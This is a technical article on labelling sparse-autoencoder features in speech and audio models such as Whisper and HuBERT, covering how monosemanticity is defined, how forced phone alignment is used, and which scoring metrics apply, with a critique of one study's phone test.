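# Labelling and measuring monosemanticity of sparse features in audio models

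## Audio models, sparse features and the missing text tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each vector of that activity with a handful of active features from a list of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one kind of input, and that a person can describe that input in a word or phrase, called the feature's label. Most SAE research concerns language models, where the evidence for a label is text. Since at least 2023, researchers have also trained SAEs on audio models, where the evidence is fragments of sound, many of them shorter than a vowel. Finding a feature's label and checking that the feature has only one therefore require methods that research on text did not need.

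### From a recording to a sequence of frames

Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription model, is one of two speech models that recur throughout this research. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching transcripts, cut into 30-second segments. Its input is a spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands. Each column covers 25 milliseconds, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of sound yield 3,000 columns, the input size that *DiCoW* (2025), a paper on adapting Whisper, gives. Two convolution layers then blend neighbouring columns. The second moves in steps of two, which leaves 1,500 vectors, one for each 20-millisecond time step, or frame. The encoder, a stack of transformer layers, updates all 1,500 vectors at each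 layer, and a decoder produces the transcript from the result.

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) never receives a transcript. Seven convolution layers shorten the raw waveform by a factor of 320, which gives one frame per 20 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second. During training, spans of ten frames are hidden, and the model predicts which cluster each hidden frame belongs to. The clusters come from k-means, which sorts vectors into a fixed number of clusters by similarity. For the base model, the first round of training uses 100 clusters of simple acoustic measurements, and the second uses 500 clusters of the model's own intermediate vectors. HuBERT-base trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks. It has 12 transformer layers and 768 numbers per frame, the same as Whisper-small's encoder, which makes the two convenient to compare.

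Whisper's training task favours information that helps to produce a transcript, while HuBERT's favours information that makes a stretch of sound predictable from its surroundings. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) cites earlier analyses which suggest that Whisper's early layers mostly encode loudness contours and fine spectral detail, while deeper layers encode more phonetic and articulatory information. A list of speech sounds may therefore suit a late layer but miss most of what an early layer represents.

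An audio-language model answers questions about a recording in text. In *Voxtral* (2025), a Whisper encoder supplies 50 frames a second, an adapter reduces them by a factor of four, and a language model takes the resulting vectors as input. Each vector represents 80 milliseconds of audio. In *AR&D* (2026), Faisal, Ta and colleagues trained SAEs on activation vectors from the language model of another such system, Qwen2-Audio, taken after layers 5, 16 and 26. An "audio feature" can thus belong to a frame in an audio encoder or to a position in a language model that represents a piece of sound.

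### Neurons, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Within a transformer, the vector for a frame travels through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Each layer also contains an MLP, a small network that expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and compresses it again. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reserves the word "neuron" for one coordinate of the expanded vector, which is typically four times as wide as the residual stream. Other researchers also use the word for a coordinate of the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each MLP coordinate separately, so a single coordinate may mean something by itself. No comparable operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream, which is why *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), an early study of the smallest Whisper model,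 inspects MLP neurons directly but uses an SAE for the residual stream.

Even MLP neurons can seem more selective than they are. In that study, one encoder neuron appeared to respond to a single speech sound when the author listened only to the clips that activated it most, but clips from other activation levels revealed responses to "sh", "ch" and "j". Another neuron responded to a hard "c" and to "g". The sounds in each group are similar, so it is debatable how unrelated they are. A later post on the same small model, hosted by Mozilla, also reports that many MLP neurons correspond well to a recognisable sound and some respond to several.

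The usual explanation is superposition. A model can use more properties of its input than it has coordinates, so it represents each property as a direction, which is a combination of many coordinates, and these directions overlap. The overlap causes limited interference because few properties are present at any one moment. Each coordinate then contributes to many directions and looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

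An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ corresponds to one feature, and multiplying that row by $x$ measures how strongly the frame matches the feature. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ small.

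Because $f(x)$ is longer than $x$, an SAE with no further restriction could reach a small error by copying the input. The function $\sigma$ prevents this. In the TopK variant, it keeps the $k$ largest entries for each frame and sets the rest to zero; Faisal and colleagues set $k$ to 250. BatchTopK keeps the $k \times n$ largest entries across $n$ frames, so a frame may have more or fewer than $k$ active features. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses an older approach for music models, which adds a penalty on the sum of the activations to the error. All these variants are trained to reconstruct the input accurately from few features. The training objective doesn't measure whether those features correspond to anything a person would recognise, so that has to be tested separately.

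### AudioSAE

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, is the widest test of that question on speech encoders so far. It trained an SAE on each of the 12 encoder layers of Whisper-small and of HuBERT-base. Each SAE expands the 768 numbers of a frame eightfold, to 6,144 features, and BatchTopK keeps an average of $k = 50$ of them active per frame, less than one per cent. The 24 SAEs have 147,456 features in total, too many to check by ear.

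They chose these values after a sweep over $k$ from 25 to 200 and expansions of 8 and 32 times, where the larger expansion improved reconstruction only slightly. Some features never become active, but in every configuration the active ones numbered at least twice the width of the original vector. The team also tried EnCodec, an audio compression model, but dropped it because its SAE had about as many active features as the original vector had coordinates.

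Each SAE trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 2,500 frames, or 50 seconds of sound, and so processed just under 2,800 hours of audio. Aparin and colleagues sampled this audio from collections totalling more than 55,000 hours, most of it one set of audiobook recordings that they gave a low weight. The average batch was about 40 per cent speech, 45 per cent music and 15 per cent other sounds, so the SAEs had plenty of material from which to form features for things that no transcript mentions. Training the SAEs did not change Whisper or HuBERT. HuBERT-base had learned from audiobooks alone, so a feature for violins in that model has to be built from whatever a speech model encodes about violins.

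### How researchers label features in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has one activation vector for each. To label a feature, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE and collects the excerpts on which the feature is most active. A second language model, the explainer, receives these excerpts with the activation values, often with the most active tokens highlighted, and describes what the excerpts share, which might be "references to the 1980s". Feldhus and Kopf trace the method to 2023 work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Other groups soon applied the method to SAE features.

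A description's fit to the excerpts it came from is weak evidence that it is right, so the recipe also tests it on other text. In simulation scoring, a language model receives only the description and a new passage, and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In detection scoring, the model receives the same inputs but only has to predict whether the feature is active in the passage.

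Both tests are open to criticism. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 GPT-2 neurons reached a simulation score of 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf add that explainers tend to produce overly broad descriptions, and that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's own skill at matching patterns. Still, the procedure is practical to run on every feature, and readers can check each description against the highlighted words themselves.

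### Why the recipe fails for sound

An SAE can show which frames activate a Whisper feature most strongly, but each frame lasts only 20 milliseconds and sounds like a click when played alone. A spoken vowel often lasts around a tenth of a second, or five frames, and a bark or a piano chord lasts longer. Faisal and colleagues make the same point about Qwen2-Audio, whose individual audio tokens are too short to reliably contain a complete or meaningful sound. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* uses two-second clips and turns up the volume around the frame where the feature peaks. The listener then hears a word or two, a voice, room acoustics and some background noise, and has to guess which of them the feature responds to.

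The frame's position is also an uncertain guide to what set the feature off. Before the transformer layers begin, a Whisper frame already covers more than its 20 milliseconds. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) treats it as 25 milliseconds of audio, and the two convolutions, each three columns wide, stretch that to 65. The encoder's attention then lets every frame draw on the whole 30-second segment, including sound that comes later. In practice most of the influence seems to come from nearby. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* tested this on a short sample by restricting each frame to its nearest neighbours:

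| Neighbours allowed on each side | Time on each side | Resulting transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 75 frames | 1.5 seconds | roughly right, with missing and wrong words |
| 50 frames | 1 second | begins correctly, then breaks down |
| 20 frames | 0.4 seconds | three words |
| 10 frames | 0.2 seconds | empty |

One clip on the smallest model gives only a rough estimate of the distance, but it suggests that the relevant stretch is closer to a second than to a fiftieth of a second. The same study found that frames after the end of speech attend back to the last of the speech, so a feature can be active during silence because of a word that has already finished. Aparin and colleagues also note that features with access to sound on both sides may activate at the end of a word or sound. Tokens in a language model carry context too, but the explainer receives that context as text, and the highlighted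 token is still a legible word.

Audio has no equivalent of the text token, which comes from a fixed vocabulary and has a spelling that can be highlighted. Hsu and colleagues list the lack of such a vocabulary among the basic difficulties of learning from speech, along with the lack of marked boundaries between sound units. HuBERT's clusters serve as a makeshift vocabulary, but a reader can't tell from a cluster's number what sound it represents. Paek and colleagues find a similar obstacle in models that generate audio, which work on compressed codes whose individual meanings are obscure.

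A transcript can only partly replace the missing text tokens. It lacks timing unless someone adds it, and it leaves out how the words sound. Faisal and colleagues give the example of "I'm fine", which can express contentment or anger depending on the tone. Sounds such as rain or a guitar have no transcript.

Finally, a text-only explainer cannot take the audio evidence as input. The scoring step has the same problem, because the simulator would have to predict 50 values for every second of a recording it cannot process. Models that accept audio exist, but Paek and colleagues judged in 2025 that these models could not yet characterise features as reliably as language models do for text. This obstacle is the most likely to shrink as audio models improve, but even with better models, some frames would still be too short and some activations would still have causes outside the frame.

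### Four substitutes for the highlighted token

Researchers have replaced the missing text in four ways. One, for speech, is forced alignment, in which a program uses a recording's known transcript to mark when each phone, or speech sound, occurs. This gives every frame a label, so researchers can count how often a feature is active on each phone. Aparin and colleagues do this with 1,000 recordings of read speech. Forced alignment has the finest timing of the four methods, but it covers only speech and only the sounds in the aligner's inventory.

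Annotated recordings let researchers also label features for laughter, sneezing, alarms or a speaker's emotion. People have already tagged the clips in collections such as FSD50K, so a researcher can search for features whose activity separates clips with a given tag from the rest. However, a tag usually applies to a whole clip, so it gives little information about when the sound occurs, and a feature for something nobody tagged stays unlabelled.

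Captioning models make it possible to label features without a fixed list of labels. A captioning model describes each of a feature's top-activating clips in a sentence, and a language model condenses the sentences into one label. This resembles the method used for text models, except that the language model works from captions instead of the original examples, so any detail the captions omit is lost. Human listeners can also play the clips and write a description, or rate one that a machine has proposed. Faisal and colleagues asked expert annotators to do both for 50 concepts, out of the 5,000 features that their procedure selects for naming.

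## What it means for a sound feature to have one meaning

All four methods produce a label for almost any feature, including one that responds to several unrelated sounds, so a label doesn't show that a feature has only one meaning. Whether it has only one depends on what counts as a single meaning.

### A definition

Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on which inputs count as unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, describes polysemantic neurons as responding to "mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs". One MLP neuron in that model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), specifies that the concepts appear unrelated "from a human perspective", which makes human judgement part of the definition.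 For audio, Faisal and colleagues define a monosemantic feature as one that consistently captures a single characteristic, such as rising pitch.

These phrases don't settle how consistent the feature has to be, or what makes a characteristic single. An exact definition needs a vocabulary $V$ of permitted labels, a collection $D$ of recordings and a range $R$ of activation values. For a feature $j$ and a label $c$ from $V$, the precision is

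$$P_j(c) = \frac{\text{frames in } D \text{ where } f_j \text{ lies in } R \text{ and } c \text{ is present}}{\text{frames in } D \text{ where } f_j \text{ lies in } R}$$

The feature is monosemantic, relative to $V$, $D$ and $R$, if a single label has a precision close to 1 and the precision stays close to 1 when $R is cut into narrower bands. The label also has to be much rarer in $D$ as a whole than where the feature fires. Otherwise, a feature that fires at random on a dataset containing only speech would count as a perfect speech detector.

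*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) uses a stricter definition, a one-to-one match between a neuron and an input feature, which excludes units that share a concept. Few speech features would meet it. Aparin and colleagues deleted SAE features in order of how well they distinguished the spoken letter "A" from other vowels, and had to delete 1,152 of the 6,144 before "A" almost disappeared. Each of those features might still respond to only one kind of sound, and so count as monosemantic under the definition by precision, which applies to one feature at a time.

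### Accuracy, coverage and effect

The label a researcher gives a feature may not be the best one. Aparin and colleagues found a feature that activates on the sound "ba", which their captioning procedure labelled "a man is speaking". The label is poor, but the feature may well have one meaning. Conversely, a label sometimes fits the top-activating clips even though the feature responds to something else at lower values. Even a label based on every active frame can describe only some of the sounds that activate a feature. Aparin and colleagues assign a phone to a feature if the phone is present in more than half of the feature's active frames, so the rest may contain other sounds.

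Coverage, or recall, is the share of a concept's occurrences on which the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues call this sensitivity, call precision specificity, and consider specificity more important for ruling out polysemanticity. Their best-known example is a feature for Arabic script. It often misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature fires there instead. These misses make the first feature incomplete but don't give it a second meaning. Aparin and colleagues report something similar in speech, where many features that correlate with listeners' brain activity respond mostly to particular vowels but not to every instance of them.

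Many studies combine precision and recall in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which doesn't show whether one is lower than the other. Aparin and colleagues' best feature for whispered speech, in the fourth layer of HuBERT, has an F1 of 0.6. A monosemantic feature that fires only on whispering would get that score if it missed 57 per cent of whispering. A feature that fires on all whispering would also get it if 57 per cent of its activity fell on other sounds, but that feature would not be monosemantic.

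Whether a feature affects the model's output is a separate question from whether it has one meaning. Konstantine Sadov turned down an SAE feature that seemed to represent "th" in Whisper's smallest model, and "th" vanished from several places in the transcript (*Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, a Mozilla-hosted post, 2024). This is good evidence that Whisper uses the feature for "th", but it doesn't rule out a second meaning, because the test recording may not have contained whatever else activates the feature. A feature can also have one meaning without affecting the output. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE learns from activations alone, so it could find structure in the data that the network never uses. They therefore test specificity, sensitivity and downstream effect separately.

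### Neurons 0 and 1 of Whisper tiny

The definition is harder to apply to real sounds, as two neurons in the smallest Whisper model show. Ellena Reid described them in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, and Sadov examined them again a year later. Both are MLP neurons in the third of the encoder's four layers, which is block 2 in the code because numbering starts at zero.

Reid searched 10,000 two-second clips for those that most strongly activated each of the first 50 neurons in this MLP. She labelled 40 of the neurons, and eight of the labels join alternatives with a slash, such as "b/d" or "j/ch/sh". The labels can mislead because they are spellings rather than phonetic symbols. Neuron 3's label, "c/q", looks like two sounds, but English speakers usually pronounce both letters as "k".

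Neuron 0 has the label "m", and Sadov's search confirmed the label. He then looked at the neuron's most negative values. If the neuron encoded "m" linearly, these should have indicated that "m" was absent, but they also fell on "m". According to the notes to his software, *FREUD*, the rest of the first 50 neurons appear to follow the same pattern.

The size of the negative values may explain part of this. The values that Sadov inspected are outputs of the GELU function,

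$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $z$ is the neuron's input and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The function has no upper limit, but it never falls below about −0.17. It reaches that minimum when $z$ is about −0.75 and returns towards zero as $z$ becomes more negative. The most negative output therefore indicates a middling input, not the opposite of "m". If the input to neuron 0 usually lies well below −0.75 and rises steeply during an "m", the output has to dip to its minimum on the way up and again on the way down. Sadov noticed dips of this kind around the peaks of neuron 1, with values between −0.17 and −0.15, and took them as evidence against linear encoding. They could be a by-product of the function, though neither he nor Reid tested this.

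In either case, neuron 0 is not a clear example of polysemanticity, because the same label fits both ends of its range, at least in the clips Sadov inspected. But the assumption that reversing an activation's sign reverses its meaning fails here. The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues avoid this problem by setting all negative feature values to zero.

Neuron 1 is more disputed. Reid called it polysemantic because it responds to "sh", "ch" and "j". Sadov heard "j" at the highest activation values and "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr" at lower ones. He considered this weaker evidence of polysemanticity because all of these sound somewhat like "j". In his interpretation, the neuron detects one sound, and a lower value means lower confidence that the sound is present.

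A phonetician could label the neuron with a single articulatory class and call it monosemantic, because "sh", "ch", "j", "tr" and "dr" are all made in a similar way. To make "sh", "ch" or "j", a speaker forces air through a narrow gap just behind the gum ridge. "Ch" begins with a brief closure and continues as "sh", and "j" is the same movement as "ch" with the vocal cords vibrating. Many English speakers pronounce "tr" and "dr" almost as "chr" and "jr". "S" fits less well because the gap is further forward, but it belongs to a broader class of hissing consonants, the sibilants. The hard "c" and "g" of neuron 3, Reid's other polysemantic example, differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate.

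The two readings predict different responses. If the neuron's value reflects certainty about "j", it should fall when noise obscures a "j", and a "sh" should produce a high value only when it is easy to mistake for "j". If the neuron detects the whole class, a clear "sh" should activate it about as strongly as a clear "j". It should also respond to the "zh" in "measure", a member of the class that neither author mentions. Sadov's ranking, with "j" at the top, favours his own reading over an even response to the class. But he ranked the clips by ear and does not report how often each sound occurs in each range. He also found isolated negative values, mostly on "s" and occasionally on "r" and "t", which neither reading easily explains.

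Studies of language models give mixed evidence on whether a neuron's meanings occupy separate activation ranges. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that most polysemantic neurons respond to different concepts at characteristic activation values with limited overlap, although some overlap completely. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that a neuron's categories overlap across its range, and that the mixture becomes more uniform as activation rises. If neuron 1 responded to different sounds in separate ranges, a researcher could label each range, but the neuron would still have several meanings over its full range and so wouldn't be monosemantic.

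### Sparse features that still combine sounds

Sparse autoencoders should separate such mixtures. Sadov trained one with a dictionary of 200 features on the residual stream after the same layer of Whisper tiny. Feature 85 responds to "m" and feature 101 to "ch/sh". Feature 17 responds to the boundary between two words, even when there is no silence between them. A list of phones would have no entry for feature 17, although "word boundary" describes it.

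Sadov suspects that 200 features are too few for every relevant sound to have its own, and that this is why many respond to a combination of similar phones. English has only about 40 phonemes, but the SAE also has to represent voices, noise and position within the recording. It has fewer features than the 384 dimensions of Whisper tiny's residual stream, which it is meant to decompose.

Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because Sadov's larger dictionaries also combine sounds. A second SAE on Whisper tiny, with thousands of features, has a feature for "p/b". An SAE on the much larger Whisper large-v3, with more than 36,000 features, has one for "t/d". The sounds in each pair differ only in voicing. Perhaps the SAEs failed to separate them, or perhaps Whisper represents what they share as a distinct property and uses other features for the voicing. A listener who hears only the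 top-activating clips can't tell which is true.

The problem is greater outside speech. Sadov trained another SAE on the middle layer of a large Whisper model, using general audio, and searched for its features in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. One feature responds to sirens, animal cries and infant cries, another to bells, buzzing and honking, and a third to animal bleating, human laughter and bird calls. Someone who sorts sounds by their source would call all three polysemantic, but someone who sorts them by acoustic shape might describe the first as a loud, sustained tone that slides in pitch, and count that as one meaning.

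### Vocabulary, recordings and range

These cases support the general claim that a feature has one meaning only relative to a vocabulary, a set of recordings and a range of activation.

A feature responds to particular stretches of sound, and we need descriptions to group those sounds into kinds. The sounds that activate the siren feature count as one kind or three, depending on which descriptions are available. The vocabulary can also lack a suitable description. In the forum discussion of *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid says she found no "listenable" features in the first two encoder layers and guesses that the features there respond to frequency patterns instead of recognisable sounds. If so, a label of "none" reflects the lack of a term for the pattern and doesn't show that the feature has no meaning.

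Whether a feature seems to have one meaning also depends on how broad the labels are. Replacing a label with a broader one that includes it can never lower precision, because every frame that fits the first label also fits the second. For example, every frame that contains "j" also contains a sibilant, and every sibilant in speech is a consonant. A researcher can therefore make almost any speech feature look monosemantic by choosing a broad enough label. Recall usually falls, however, because the broader label applies to many frames on which the feature is inactive. "A man is speaking" may be true of most clips that activate the "ba" feature, but the feature is inactive during nearly everything that men say. Labels that are too narrow can make a feature seem to have many meanings. With one label for each phone in each phonetic context, a feature for every kind of "t" would seem to have dozens.

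The choice of recordings can also make a feature seem to have only one meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that single neurons in a language model can seem to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex. It attributes this partly to common text collections covering only a narrow part of possible English. Speech collections are narrow too. Sadov's instructions for repeating the Whisper tiny experiments use LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, where a neuron for "sh" has little chance to respond to steam, rain or a cymbal. Reid similarly warns that her reliance on examples from one dataset may bias the features towards it.

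The most direct evidence comes from vision models and concerns the range of activation. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found the best label for each. Earlier work by Mu and Andreas had inspected only the highest activations and judged 31 per cent of neurons to be polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels for all five ranges were related, and the figure rose to about 85 per cent of 128 neurons. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. They judged by eye whether labels were related, and they describe the percentages as only an indication.

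Many audio studies look only at the clips that represent a feature best. Faisal and colleagues compute each feature's monosemanticity score from the four clips that represent it best and the four that represent it least, out of more than 118,000. The score does not cover the clips in between, the range where Reid heard the additional sounds of neurons 1 and 3.

High activations arguably deserve more weight than low ones. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature has a precision of 25 per cent when it is barely active and 98 per cent at high activation. They argue that high activations matter most because they change the model's predictions more, though they consider this argument strong only for one-layer models like theirs. Low activations may also carry little information. In the network that La Rosa and colleagues studied most closely, 93 per cent of neurons had an "unspecialized" lowest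 activation range, with labels such as "black or blue or grey" that their method also produced for untrained networks. Requiring a feature to have one meaning at every activation above zero would therefore count noise as a second meaning. A cut-off is reasonable, but it should be low enough to include any activity that affects the output.

### Whether this makes the notion arbitrary

A sceptic can object that whether a feature is monosemantic depends on the researcher's choices. Every feature has one meaning if the only label is "sound", but no feature does if each recording has its own label. A researcher who hears "sh", "ch" and "j" in a feature's recordings can decide afterwards whether to call them three sounds or one class. The researcher can also choose the recordings and the cut-off, so a study could report almost any proportion of monosemantic features.

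The objection holds for labels that researchers choose after listening. They can best answer it by fixing the vocabulary, recordings and activation range in advance, then measuring precision on sound that nobody used to find or name the feature. For neuron 1, a researcher could write down three nested labels: "j"; the class of "sh", "ch", "j" and "zh"; and all sibilants. The test would cover every activation above a stated value in new recordings, including some without speech. If precision were 0.4 for "j", 0.95 for the class and 0.97 for sibilants, the class would be the right label because it is the narrowest that fits nearly all the activations. The neuron would be monosemantic at that level of description. If a third of the activations occurred on hand claps and door hinges, all three labels would fail.

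Bricken and colleagues come close to this procedure with their Arabic feature. They define Arabic script by its Unicode characters, which anyone can check without reference to the feature, and measure precision at every level of activation. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of those on which the feature is active, so a broad label does not explain the result. They acknowledge that they chose features for which such a test was easy to write. Audio has no equivalent of Unicode. Phones come closest, because a forced aligner can mark them in new recordings without using the feature, while "a sustained tone that slides in pitch" would first need an acoustic definition.

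Two teams that fix different vocabularies in advance may classify the same feature differently without either being wrong. They would still agree on many cases, such as a feature that responds to academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text, because no ordinary vocabulary has a single entry for all three. La Rosa and colleagues found that individual labels depended on the annotated dataset, but their general findings about activation ranges held when they changed it. Vocabulary matters most for features like neuron 1, which respond to plainly related sounds, and such features are common in speech.

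## Labelling features with forced alignments and phone transcripts

For speech, researchers can fix the set of labels in advance by using a standard list of phones. They usually use a forced aligner to find where each phone starts and ends, although people have corrected these boundaries by hand in a few small collections.

### How a forced aligner works

Aparin and colleagues used the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA), the most widely used program of this kind. Its developers, McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), write in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* that every aligner needs a pronunciation dictionary and an acoustic model. The dictionary turns each word of the transcript into phones, so "map" becomes /m/, /a/, /p/. If a word has several pronunciations, the aligner keeps them all as options. If a word is missing from the dictionary, a separate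 model predicts its phones from the spelling.

MFA gets the timing of each phone from its acoustic model. This is a hidden Markov model, which treats each phone as a short series of states, combined with statistical distributions that give the probability of a slice of sound in each state. The aligner cuts the recording into overlapping slices, typically one every 10 milliseconds, and searches for the path through the phones, in order, that makes the whole recording most probable. A phone starts where the path enters its first state and ends where the path leaves its last.

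The alignment is "forced" because the transcript fixes the sequence of phones. The aligner estimates when the /m/ of "map" occurred, but doesn't check that the speaker said it. According to McAuliffe and colleagues, a wrong or missing word often affects only the nearby alignment, but a small mismatch sometimes ruins the whole alignment. MFA reports quality measures for each utterance, so a researcher can discard the worst alignments before labelling features.

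TIMIT, a collection of 630 American speakers reading sentences aloud, has hand-corrected boundaries for all of its roughly 216,000 phones. The transcribers listened to the recordings, so their labels follow the sounds each speaker actually made. TIMIT also has separate symbols for the silent closure at the start of a "t", the burst that follows, and the quick tap that many Americans use in "butter". An aligner with the 39 phones of ARPAbet, a common notation for American English, would typically label all three as /t/. A feature that responds only to the burst could therefore have high recall on TIMIT and low recall on aligned speech. TIMIT's drawback is its size. It has less than five and a half hours of speech, all read from a script.

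### From phones to frames

An alignment gives each phone's start and end times, but an SAE produces one set of activations per frame, so each frame needs a label. *Comparison of sEMG Encoding Accuracy Across Speech Modes* (2026), a study of muscle signals during speech, repeats each phone's label 50 times a second for as long as the phone lasts. The labels are the 39 ARPAbet phones plus a symbol for silence.

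A simple version of the rule gives each frame the label of the phone at its centre. An /m/ that lasts from 1.00 to 1.08 seconds then gets four frames, centred on 1.01, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.07 seconds. If the aligner starts the /m/ 12 milliseconds late, the first of those four frames gets the label of the preceding phone instead.

Errors of this size are normal. McAuliffe and colleagues compared MFA's boundaries with hand-corrected ones and found a mean error of 12.1 milliseconds on TIMIT and 13.9 milliseconds on Buckeye, a collection of spontaneous speech. On both, about one boundary in six was off by more than 25 milliseconds. They excluded boundaries where the two transcriptions disagreed about the broad type of sound on either side, so these figures measure timing errors, not wrong phones.

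TIMIT's duration divided by its number of phones is about 90 milliseconds. Each phone adds roughly one boundary, and a 12-millisecond difference at each boundary means that about 13 per cent of the recording has a different label from the hand-made one. A feature that matched the hand labels perfectly would therefore have a precision of about 0.87 against the aligner's labels. The loss is greater for short phones and smaller for features that peak in the middle of a phone. Ignoring the frames next to each boundary would reduce the problem, but it would also remove half of a four-frame phone.

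### Precision, recall, F1 and lift

Once every frame has a label, scoring a feature only requires counting. Suppose a test set has 100,000 frames, 3,000 of them /m/. A feature is active on 400 frames, and 240 of those are /m/.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the feature's active frames that are /m/ | 240 / 400 | 0.60 |
| Recall | share of /m/ frames on which the feature is active | 240 / 3,000 | 0.08 |
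| Base rate | share of all frames that are /m/ | 3,000 / 100,000 | 0.03 |
| Lift | precision divided by base rate | 0.60 / 0.03 | 20 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.08 / (0.60 + 0.08) | 0.14 |

This feature gets the label /m/ under a majority rule, which requires more than half of the active frames to share a phone, but not under a rule that requires an F1 of at least 0.5. Aparin and colleagues use the majority rule for phones and, in the same paper, an F1 threshold of 0.5 for annotated sounds such as laughter, so their phone labels and sound labels meet different standards.

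As with the whispering feature in HuBERT, low recall alone can keep F1 down. If recall is below one third, F1 stays below 0.5 even with perfect precision. The F1 rule is therefore better for finding a feature that could detect /m/ by itself than for testing monosemanticity. The majority rule has the opposite weakness because it doesn't account for the other 160 frames.

Lift guards against labels that fit only because they are common. In the example, a feature firing at random on 400 frames would hit about 12 /m/ frames, and this one hits 240. Lifts for different phones aren't comparable, because lift can't exceed one divided by the base rate. That limit is 33 for /m/ but less than 2 for silence if silence fills 60 per cent of the frames. A very rare phone can also produce a large lift at low precision. With a base rate of 0.1 per cent and a precision of 0.2, the lift is 200, although four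 fifths of the feature's activity falls on other sounds.

Frames are not independent evidence, though all of these measures treat them as if they were. The 240 /m/ frames might come from 60 spoken /m/s of four frames each, perhaps all from one speaker. A feature active on only three frames, all within one spoken vowel, has a precision of 1. A careful analysis would also count separate occurrences and speakers, and require a minimum number of each.

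The 160 remaining frames are the most informative for deciding whether the feature has one meaning. If 140 of them fall on /n/ and the "ng" of "sing", then "nasal consonant" fits 380 of the 400 active frames, and the label /m/ was too narrow. If they lie immediately before or after an /m/, timing may explain them. If they are scattered over unrelated vowels and consonants, the feature either has several meanings or responds to something that a list of phones doesn't describe.

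### AudioSAE's phone test

Aparin and colleagues applied the majority rule to the SAEs for the last encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base. They labelled the features with 1,000 aligned recordings from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook speech, then used the labels to identify the phone in each frame of 1,000 LibriTTS test recordings. The accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

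The scoring behind these figures is more lenient than the accuracy measure for a phone classifier. A frame counts as correct if at least one active feature has the right label, so with 50 features active, it can count as correct even when the other 49 have the wrong label.

Random labels show how much this rule can inflate the score. If each of $n$ active features had a label drawn at random from 39 phones, the chance that at least one was right would be

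$$1 - \left(\frac{38}{39}\right)^{n}$$

For $n = 50$ this is about 73 per cent, and for $n = 10$ about 23 per cent. The calculation is only an illustration, because many features have no phone label, a threshold removes weak activations, and the paper does not report how many labelled features remain active on a typical frame. Even 50 random labels would score below the reported results, so the real labels carry information.

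Random labels are also too easy a comparison, because the majority rule guarantees that each label is right on more than half of the feature's active frames in the labelling data. If three features are active and each is right half the time, independently of the others, at least one will be right on 88 per cent of frames. With four features, the figure is 94 per cent. Real mistakes aren't independent, since one misplaced boundary can make every active feature look wrong at once. Still, the labelling rule and a handful of active features could produce a score of about 0.9 even if nearly half of each feature's activity fell on other phones, so the scores can't establish that the features are monosemantic.

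A frame counts as an error if no active feature has the right label, so correctly labelled features are active on 92 per cent of Whisper's test frames and 89 per cent of HuBERT's. Together, phone-related features therefore cover most of the speech in the test. The three-point gap between the models is harder to interpret, because the model with more labelled features per frame has an advantage.

The paper also doesn't state whether the labelling and test recordings were different. If they were the same, Aparin and colleagues tested each feature on the same frames they used to label it, and features with only a few active frames could have been labelled by chance. Even different recordings would have been very similar. LibriTTS derives from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection used to train HuBERT-base and, as part of a larger dataset, the SAEs. One of MFA's English models was also trained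 on 982 hours of LibriSpeech. The test therefore gives little indication of how well the labels would hold for conversation, noisy rooms or unfamiliar accents.

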